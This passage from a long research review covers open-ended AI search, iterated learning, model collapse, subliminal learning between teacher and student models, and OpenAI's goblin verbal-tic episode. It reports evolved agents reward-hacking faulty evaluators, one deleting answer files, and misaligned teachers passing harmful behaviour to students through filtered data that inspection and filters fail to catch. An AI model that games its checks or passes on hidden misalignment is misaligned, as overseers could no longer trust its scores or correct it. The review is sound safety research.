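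They also ask whether a search can find good candidates without ever running a dangerous one. To test this, they propose a version of MAP-Elites that must find excellent candidates for some cells of the grid without ever discovering a high-scoring candidate for certain forbidden cells.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, later presented at ICML 2026, base a further argument on the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues. By that definition, an open-ended system always has later outputs that are harder to predict than its next ones, so a safety check may not cover what comes later. Let R<sub>t</sub>(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from output A, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. The check fails if an earlier output A′ and a later output A* satisfy

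R<sub>t</sub>(A′) ≤ ε and R<sub>t</sub>(A*) > ε

The definition of open-endedness doesn't imply that this will happen, because an unpredictable output need not be harmful. POET's obstacle courses could keep surprising people indefinitely without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their argument about alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The risk depends on what the outputs can do, and is much greater for an agent that can run code outside a sandbox than for an obstacle course.

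They also argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace, because small early changes can have large effects much later. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that good records can help a lot, but agent 114 was only two modifications away from the starting agent. A lineage records what changed, but after hundreds of edits it may be very hard to tell which ones caused a particular behaviour.

Speed, novelty and safety often trade off against each other, since time spent checking candidates is not spent producing them. Sheth and colleagues' broadest claim is that the three form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. This is too strong, because checking the length of a list in the cache evaluator closed a loophole with almost no loss of speed or novelty.

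### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to test the winners on problems not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues took the best agents evolved on SWE-bench and Polyglot and tested each on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The agents had therefore gained some general skill, although the second improvement was small.

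Held-out tests can also show that a gain was smaller than it seemed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The evolved designs improved on the starting design by less in the final tests than they had during the search.

New problems don't help if the same faulty evaluator scores them. On a thousand new tasks, Agent 114 could still have earned the point for avoiding imaginary tool calls, because the checker could not have detected any such calls. The cache evaluator would also have accepted too many entries from any text.

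Using several scorers should let fewer hacks through, but the evidence for this is weaker. If two scorers each missed 10% of hacks, and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. In practice, similar scorers tend to make similar mistakes. In Rainbow Teaming, the same strange prompts confused both the target model and the classifier.

Selection makes any remaining gap more serious. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are hacks with very high scores, and a filter catches nine of them. The tenth still has the highest score, so it becomes the winner and probably a parent. The ACES repair changed what one judge could see, and the Rainbow Teaming repair replaced the judge, so neither shows that adding scorers works.

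Inspection has the best record so far. People found GenProg's deleted files, the missing markers and the oversized caches by looking closely at what the winning programs did. But this record is biased, because nobody can report a hack they didn't notice. The anecdotes in the two collections were also chosen for being striking, so they can't show how often hacks occur or what share of them inspectors catch.

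Inspecting every candidate by hand is impractical, so some systems have a model do it. AlphaEvolve's users had a critique agent that looked for known loopholes in their problem before the search began. The agent caught many common loopholes, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that hacks still often emerged during the search.

Vesper, a system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If this agent suspects a hack, the candidate can't become a parent. In the example of the four prompts, this would reduce the carrier's offspring from two to none, so the misleading instruction would disappear in one generation. But the inspecting agent can also make mistakes, as the ACES labeller did when it believed the comments.

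Designers can also limit what the model can change. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that hacks were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only selected passages. Restricting edits also rules out some useful changes.

None of these remedies prevents a candidate from doing damage while the evaluator runs it, as GenProg's candidate did when it deleted the answer files, so Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits.

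## In what sense is a model's prior a genome?

Some traits spread between models without raising any score. A model that learns from another's output picks up some traits more readily than others, depending on its prior, which is what it tends to believe or produce before it sees the data at hand. People compare this prior to a genome for two reasons, either of which could be true without the other. First, pretraining, the long initial stage of training on general text, supplies what a model knows before its own learning starts, as evolution did for animals. Second, when each learner learns from the last one's output, the prior determines what survives.

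### A genome too small for its brain

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate, so the genome must somehow specify the neural wiring behind it. Its examples include colts, which can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice, which dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when raised by foster mothers of another species.

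In a small animal, the genome could list every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and it takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 10<sup>11</sup>. A full list would therefore need

10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, less than a gigabyte. A list of the brain's connections would fill about 600,000 genomes, so the genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours".

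Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps. Rules that fit through it have to be general, so they are more likely to work in new situations. He notes that genomes can be much larger than ours, with one lungfish's more than 40 times the size, so the small size of ours may be an advantage. This is weak evidence, because a longer genome need not contain more useful information.

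Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops, an outer loop of evolution and an inner loop of learning within a lifetime. Training an artificial network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

### Compressing a network into a genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small artificial genome can specify a network that works before it has learned anything. Their genome is a small neural network that takes the binary labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces all the larger network's weights.

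The researchers trained the larger network for a while, trained the genome to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the genome's imperfect copy as the starting point for the next round. They repeated this 500 times on handwritten digits. The table compares the larger network's accuracy at "birth" with that of an ordinary network after full training. Guessing would score 10% on either task.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy at birth | Ordinary network after training |
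|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A good deal of skill can therefore fit into a very small genome, but there is less evidence that the bottleneck produces better learners. The compressed photograph network started ahead but learned no faster than a random one. A genome evolved on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. A genome from the photograph task, however, helped with house numbers as much as copying all the weights, although it was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the genome's version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy.

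The bottleneck also seemed to discourage reward hacking. Without compression, a simulated cheetah rewarded for forward speed often learned to tumble or slide on its back. With only 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

Both loops used gradient descent, and the trained weights fed back into the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. The experiment shows that compact genomes for these skills exist, but not that natural selection would produce them. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for recurrent networks on two other tasks. The generated weights worked as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible.

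*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later variant in which the genome stores a probability distribution for each connection and each new network draws its weights from those distributions, so the genome is literally a prior over weights.

### What pretraining passes on

A pretrained language model can often do a new task after few or no examples, much as a colt can walk soon after birth. Pretraining plays the role of evolution here, but what it passes on is quite unlike a genome.

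One difference is that a model's prior passes on far more information than a genome does. Zador notes that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy most or all of its connections, whereas animals inherit only what fits through the genome. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, over 20 times the capacity of the human genome, and every fine-tuned copy inherits all of it. The bottleneck comes earlier, when the model is trained on text that can be thousands of times larger than its weights.

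A prior also gets its information from a different source than a genome does. Evolution's only feedback is how many offspring an individual leaves, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on the correct next token at every step, in text by people who had already learned a great deal. The model learns facts, arguments and manners of speaking that every human generation has to learn afresh, so pretraining replaces much of a person's education as well as evolution.

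Pretraining a single model doesn't involve reproduction either. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggests that the random starting weights can count as a pool of variation, from which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. But he adds that this happens only once, with no new variation added to what survives. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, that is at most a fragment of evolution. Unlike genes, which only guide an organism's development, a model's weights are already its finished wiring.

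Despite these objections, the weaker form of the comparison holds. In both animals and models, a slow, resource-intensive process happens first and makes later learning fast.

### A chain of learners

Suppose that a person learns a language from someone who learned it from someone else. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this iterated learning, which covers any behaviour that people acquire by observing others who acquired it in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

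P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as which language the teacher speaks, and d is what the learner hears. P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the probability of hearing d if h is true, and P(d) is the overall probability of hearing d. The posterior, P(h | d), is the learner's belief in h after hearing d.

In a simple example, learners choose between two languages, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Speakers of A call a certain animal a "dax" and speakers of B call it a "wug", but each group uses the other's word 10% of the time. Each learner hears one word, chooses a language, and says one word to the next learner.

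A learner who hears "dax" gives A a posterior of (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 0.95. After "wug", the posterior for A is (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 0.21. Suppose that learners sample from the posterior, so that someone who hears "dax" adopts A 95% of the time. The chances that the pupil adopts A are then

- from a speaker of A: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21 ≈ 0.88
- from a speaker of B: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21 ≈ 0.28

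If p is the chance that one generation speaks A, the chance for the next is 0.88p + 0.28(1 − p). This equals p only when p is 0.7, which is the prior. The chain approaches that value from either direction:

| Generation | Chance of A if the first speaker used A | Chance of A if the first speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
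| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens with any number of hypotheses. If the speakers' languages are already distributed according to the prior, what they say is distributed as P(d), and the next generation's languages are distributed as

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over everything a learner might hear. The first speaker provides only one piece of evidence, while the prior influences every generation. More data per generation makes the chain slower to forget its starting point but doesn't change where it ends up.

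Language B never dies out in the example. After many generations, 30% of such chains are using it at any given time, so convergence to the prior does not mean that the more probable language replaces the other.

There is no selection in this chain of learners. Each learner teaches exactly one other, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from the second term, the difference between parent and offspring. The language is the genome because it is copied from learner to learner, while each learner supplies the prior anew. The prior therefore acts like a bias in mutation, and Griffiths and Kalish compare the changes introduced by learning to mutation and drift.

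The result assumes that all learners have the same prior, know how often speakers make errors, and hear only the previous generation, with no other evidence about the world. It also assumes that a chain can get from any language to any other. If languages A and B shared no words and their speakers never made errors, every chain would keep its first language forever.

### Choosing the likeliest hypothesis

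The outcome changes if learners always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In the example, a learner who hears "dax" always chooses A, and one who hears "wug" always chooses B. Each generation copies the word it heard, and errors go both ways equally often, so A settles at 0.5 and the prior has no effect.

With slightly different data it can have too much. Suppose that half of what learners hear is a word common to both languages, which tells them nothing. Those who hear it always choose A. Using the formulas of Griffiths and Kalish, the three cases compare as follows:

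| What the learner hears | Long-run share of A, sampling | Long-run share of A, choosing the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The right word 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The same, but half the words are common to both languages | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| The right word 65% of the time | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In the second case, any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same 0.92, so a weak preference looks like a strong one. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, found that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way. In their model, learners preferred regular languages, and the languages became much more regular than that preference would suggest. They became more regular when each learner heard less, but the strength of the preference made no difference.

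People behave somewhat similarly. In an experiment by Tamariz and Kirby, participants copied a drawing in a chain, each working from the previous person's copy. The drawings became simpler down the chain when participants copied from memory, but stayed about as complex as the original when participants could see the drawing they were copying.

*Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) showed that learners who sample also do not converge to the prior when they learn from several teachers. With a prior of 0.7 for one language, 5% errors and equal numbers of speakers at the start, that language's share of speakers settled at 0.7 if each learner heard one utterance. With two utterances from separately chosen speakers, it settled at 0.92, and with three at 0.986. Learners had to pick a single language even when the evidence was mixed, so they favoured the majority disproportionately.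 With several teachers, the language with the lower prior can therefore win if it starts with a large enough majority.

Inferring a prior from behaviour is risky because a weak bias can produce the same behaviour as a strong one. Kirby describes simulations in which genes set the learners' priors and learners who matched the community's language had more offspring. One population started with no preference and another with an absolute one, but both ended up almost unanimous in their language and with only a very weak innate bias. Selection could not maintain the strong bias because culture had made the behaviour of weakly and strongly biased learners the same.

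### Chains of language models

Language models only roughly match either kind of learner. They usually generate text by sampling, so a chain of prompts and answers might resemble a learner that samples its hypotheses. For training, Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient descent in neural networks can be interpreted as choosing the most likely hypothesis. Models trained on one another's outputs may therefore exaggerate a bias that a chain of prompts would only reveal.

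Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarise stories from earlier experiments on people, then summarise the summaries. Details that fitted gender stereotypes survived better than those that didn't, and the model also favoured negative, social and threatening content, as people do. It presumably learned these preferences from human writing, though asking a model to summarise can also lead it to keep whatever seems dramatic.

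Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2024) ran longer chains in which models rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. They tracked properties such as length, positivity and toxicity. These tended to move towards typical values, more strongly when the instruction was looser. This fits the theory, because a loose instruction preserves less of the previous text and leaves more to the prior. The theory also fits Gurkan and colleagues' experiment, in which mutated programs drifted back to familiar forms.

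Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths (2024) used the convergence result to estimate GPT-4's prior. They ran chains with the model and took the end state as the estimate. On several tasks, it resembled priors that earlier studies had found in people. The estimate depends on the assumption that GPT-4 samples from something like a posterior.

Yi Ren and colleagues (2024) applied the same Bayesian account to models that learn from earlier models' outputs, and found that small initial biases can grow over generations. They also tested a remedy, an extra stage in which outputs must pass a check before the next generation learns from them. This adds selection to the chain, so whoever designs the check can influence which biases grow.

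### Model collapse

Text written by language models now appears on the web, where developers gather training data. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* had already compared iterated learning with successive rounds of machine learning, in which a system's output influences the people whose behaviour it learns from next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case, where each model trains on the previous model's output.

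Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, fine-tuned the next on the first one's output, and so on. The models got worse, and after several generations a passage about church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers call this model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and later the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original text.

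The main cause is sampling. Suppose that a turn of phrase appears in 1% of sentences and each model trains on 100 sentences from the last. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. A model that reproduces only what it has seen can never bring the phrase back. If H is the chance that two random sentences differ in whether they use it, and N is the number of sentences in each sample, then on average

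H<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − 1/N) × H<sub>t</sub>

Biologists use the same equation for genetic drift in a small population. A Bayesian learner whose prior gave the phrase some probability would occasionally reinvent it, so its chain would converge to the prior instead of losing all variety. Real models probably fall between these two outcomes.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data at each generation with adding the new outputs to everything collected so far, including the original human data. In a simple statistical model, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the error after n generations with replacement was n times the original error. With accumulation it was at most

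1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and at most 1.55 times in the second. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its errors count for less and less. Accumulation also prevented collapse in their experiments with small language models and image generators. Shumailov and colleagues' own results point the same way, since keeping 10% of the original data left only minor degradation.

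This reply is convincing against the prediction that models will deteriorate without limit, because the original data keeps later models from drifting ever further. Synthetic data may still do harm, though. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in a theoretical model that even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They also call this collapse, although nothing gets worse from one generation to the next, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

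Most analyses on both sides also assume that models train on unfiltered output. In practice, people publish the answers they like and developers discard text that looks bad. This selection can slow the loss of quality or favour whatever the filter overrates. But a filter can remove only what it detects, and some traits pass from model to model through data that shows no sign of them.

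## Can a trait pass from one model to the next through training data without being noticed?

Developers often train a new model, the student, on text from an existing model, the teacher. This practice, known as distillation, is an inexpensive way to pass on skills. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can sometimes pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Developers usually filter the text before training and assume that this can't happen.

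### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues used two copies of the same model. They gave the first copy, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before everything else in the context) telling it that it loved owls. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and a filter removed any reply that contained anything else. The researchers fine-tuned the second copy on these lists, without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

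In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, student models trained on numbers generated by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The increase therefore depended on the numbers coming from a teacher with that preference.

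The method that passed on a fondness for owls also passed on misalignment. When the teacher was misaligned, its student began to give harmful answers, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through more realistic data, including computer code and a misaligned teacher's written reasoning about maths problems. The filter had kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the right answer, but students trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

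The filters might have missed some hint of the trait. Cloud and colleagues looked for hints by asking language models to classify the data, testing whether a model could detect the trait from examples in its context, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. They also found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the numbers had contained a hint of owls that any model could pick up, the Qwen student should have picked it up too.

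Transmission did work between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. The *Nature* version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, says that the two base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched". Common ancestry also matters in model merging.

### Why a student moves towards its teacher

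Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs on any data moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

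Δ = ηJ<sup>T</sup>Jδ

where η is the size of the step. The product of the two changes in weights shows whether they point in the same direction:

δ · Δ = η|Jδ|²

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the trait doesn't change the teacher's outputs on the training data.

In an invented example, a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, a and b, both set to 0. The model's preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Raising the teacher's a to 1 gives it a strong preference for owls and makes it write 1, while the student still writes 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step towards the teacher's number raises both of the student's weights by 0.1. This slightly increases the student's preference for owls, although it was trained only on a number. If training continues, both weights approach 0.5, so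 the student writes the same number as the teacher and has half its preference for owls. If the student came from a different base model that calculated its number as b − a, the same training would lower a and reduce its preference for owls.

The effect also occurs in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment in which the network has two sets of outputs that share the same inner layers. The teacher is trained to name digits with one set. The other set, the "ghost" outputs, is not trained, but it changes because the shared layers change. The student is then trained to copy the ghost outputs for images of random noise. It learns to classify digits without ever seeing a digit or the teacher's answer for one.

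The theorem covers only the first small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that a student keeps moving towards a teacher that is far from their common starting point. For the digit network, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the student's updates stayed aligned with the trait over many steps, and that this alignment contributed to the transfer. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the owl-loving teacher had a different prompt from the student but the same weights, so δ was zero.

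### From a prompt to a direction

Researchers then looked for the part of the data that carries the trait. Amir Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that the model links some numbers to particular animals, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of "087". Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait still transferred when they trained only on numbers without such links. They traced the transfer to a small share of the tokens, which they call divergence tokens. These are the rare positions in a list where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write different digits. When they excluded these tokens from training, the effect mostly disappeared.

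This shows where the signal is, but not how a few unusual digits make a student like owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activity. They measured how a prompt about loving cats changed the teacher's activity on average, and used that average change as a steering vector.

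The teacher's numbers still passed on the preference when the researchers added the vector and left out the prompt, but not when they removed the vector and kept the prompt. The students had developed a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the trait. So the prompt acts roughly like a constant push on the teacher's activity, and fine-tuning gives the student weights that produce much the same push.

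This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals with a Qwen model. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vectors couldn't make the model prefer the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The account also explains why transfer fails between unrelated models, which have different internal directions for the same concepts.

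### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each matrix:

W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r)BA

Here W<sub>0</sub> is the original matrix and α is a constant. As in EGGROLL's noise, A and B are thin matrices and r is the rank. At rank 8, the correction to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has only 65,536 trainable numbers.

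Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists of numbers. The table shows how often the student's answers contained the teacher's favourite animal:

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
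| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

Each preference transferred best at some intermediate rank, and little or not at all by rank 512. None of them transferred with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found the same in three different models.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and students trained with this prompt mostly showed the preference only when they were tested with it too. At rank 32, for example, wolves appeared in 50.4% of answers with the prompt and 12.9% without it. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared. A safety test that uses a different system prompt might therefore miss the trait.

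If the effect required LoRA, it would matter less to laboratories that train all of a model's weights. But the digit network shows the effect without LoRA, so "artifact" is too strong a word. It is also unclear whether the strongest results with language models used LoRA, because they came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service and, as Nief and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's method.

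There is also direct evidence against the claim. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that handles both text and images on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher model, then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. For the prompt "My favorite animal.", students trained with LoRA raised the share of cat pictures by 9.9 percentage points, and fully fine-tuned students raised it by 21.4 points (95% interval 12.5 to 30.2).

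That result comes from two students and one animal, so it doesn't show how common the effect is under full fine-tuning. It may differ from the earlier results because of the model, the measure or the amount of data. Amjith and colleagues collected 100,000 lists per teacher, ten times as many as the two earlier studies used. In their LoRA experiments, more data produced a much larger effect on how the student represented images.

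They also found that students may acquire a topic from their teacher rather than the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. This form of inheritance is therefore rather unreliable, because a student can acquire a trait that its teacher never had. The teacher's attitude did matter for some traits. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teacher loved it, but only 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

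### Drift along a trait direction

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how the effect builds up during training. For each list of numbers r, they calculate a preference gap:

G = log P(r | trait prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

The gap is positive if the trait prompt makes the list more likely. Suppose that an owl-loving teacher ends a list with 61 or 58 equally often, while a neutral model writes 61 40% of the time and 58 60% of the time. The gap is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, for a list ending in 61, and log(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, for one ending in 58. Some lists are therefore evidence against the trait, but the average gap for this teacher is 0.02. Liu and colleagues prove that the average can't be negative for text that the teacher writes under its trait prompt. A student that trains on thousands of such lists gets many small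 pushes that, on average, go in the same direction.

Whether the pushes add up depends on everything else that happens in training. If S is the total push from the gaps and N is the total of all other influences on the student's movement along the trait direction, then

drift = S + N

and the student drifts towards the trait whenever S is larger than the size of N. This is little more than bookkeeping, so the support has to come from the experiments.

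A list's gap only weakly predicted the effect of training on it, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with its student's drift at 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase is expected, because averaging over a group reduces noise.

They also tried to stop the drift by adding a penalty during training whenever the student moved too far along the trait direction. Without the penalty, training raised a Qwen student's share of harmful answers from 0% to 29.5% and its preference for owls from 1.1% to 30.7%. With the penalty, the figures were 6.4% and 1.7%, and the student learned the number task about equally well. This is better evidence for their account than the correlations are, because limiting the drift also reduced the behaviours.

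Their experiments also confirm that traits pass poorly between unrelated models. Even when each student trained on the quarter of a teacher's lists with the highest gaps by the student's own calculation, almost nothing crossed over:

| Student | Owls, same base model as teacher | Owls, highest with another base model | Harmful answers, same base model | Harmful answers, highest with another base model |
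|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 2.1% | 45.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama | 6.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | 29.3% | 2.1% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

The Llama student hardly became harmful even when its teacher was another Llama, so a shared base model is not enough on its own.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Divergence tokens are the places in the data where the teacher's trait shows, the steering vector is what the student learns from them, and drift is the gradual process of learning it. The studies disagree about optimizers and about full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transfers only with optimizers that adjust the step size separately for each weight, while Nief and colleagues found a similar effect with plain gradient descent on the same Qwen model. Liu and colleagues can't help resolve the disagreement about full fine-tuning because all their students used LoRA.

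### The goblins

A trait can also pass visibly from one model to another. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar with them, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very alarmed, but such mentions became even more common with GPT-5.4.

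This time OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference, so the company also looked at training.

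OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI then tracked the words during training. As they became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

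The company also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often, and some of its answers become examples for further training.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

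OpenAI showed that the Nerdy personality's reward favoured words such as "goblin", that the habit of using them grew both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and that the words were in GPT-5.5's training data. It says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training to everything else. Something else in training could have made the words more common under both conditions. OpenAI reports no run that removed only the Nerdy reward or only the goblin examples, so the contribution of each is unknown. The inference is still plausible, because no other explanation accounts so easily for the habit being concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

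It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or whether they became more common because they appeared in playful writing that scored highly for other reasons. OpenAI doesn't report rescoring the same answers with those words removed, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What filtering can and cannot catch

In the goblin case, a word filter can remove the habit from the data, but only after someone has noticed it. The search for creature words found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate. A filter broad enough to catch every creature would therefore delete useful text, while a narrow one would miss any tic that wasn't on its list. The filter also has to be in place before training starts, and it wasn't for GPT-5.5.

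In the owl experiments, there are no words to remove, so a developer could try to estimate how much each training token contributed to the trait and delete those that contributed most. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested several methods. One mostly selected divergence tokens, and for most animals the tokens it rated as influential had no effect once the divergence tokens were removed. But students trained only on the tokens rated least influential sometimes acquired the trait as strongly as students trained on a random selection, so the filter would have failed in those cases. Divergence tokens were also a less useful guide for another model, OLMo.

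Rewriting the data has had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trait survived rewriting when teacher and student were the same model. A model that paraphrases the data may also add traits of its own.

Using a teacher with a different base model blocks most of the transfer through numbers. It wouldn't have stopped mentions of goblins from spreading, because a student with any base model can learn to imitate a word it sees often. Less obvious habits may also pass between model families when the data is richer than a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe behaviour passed between families through filtered records of agents at work.

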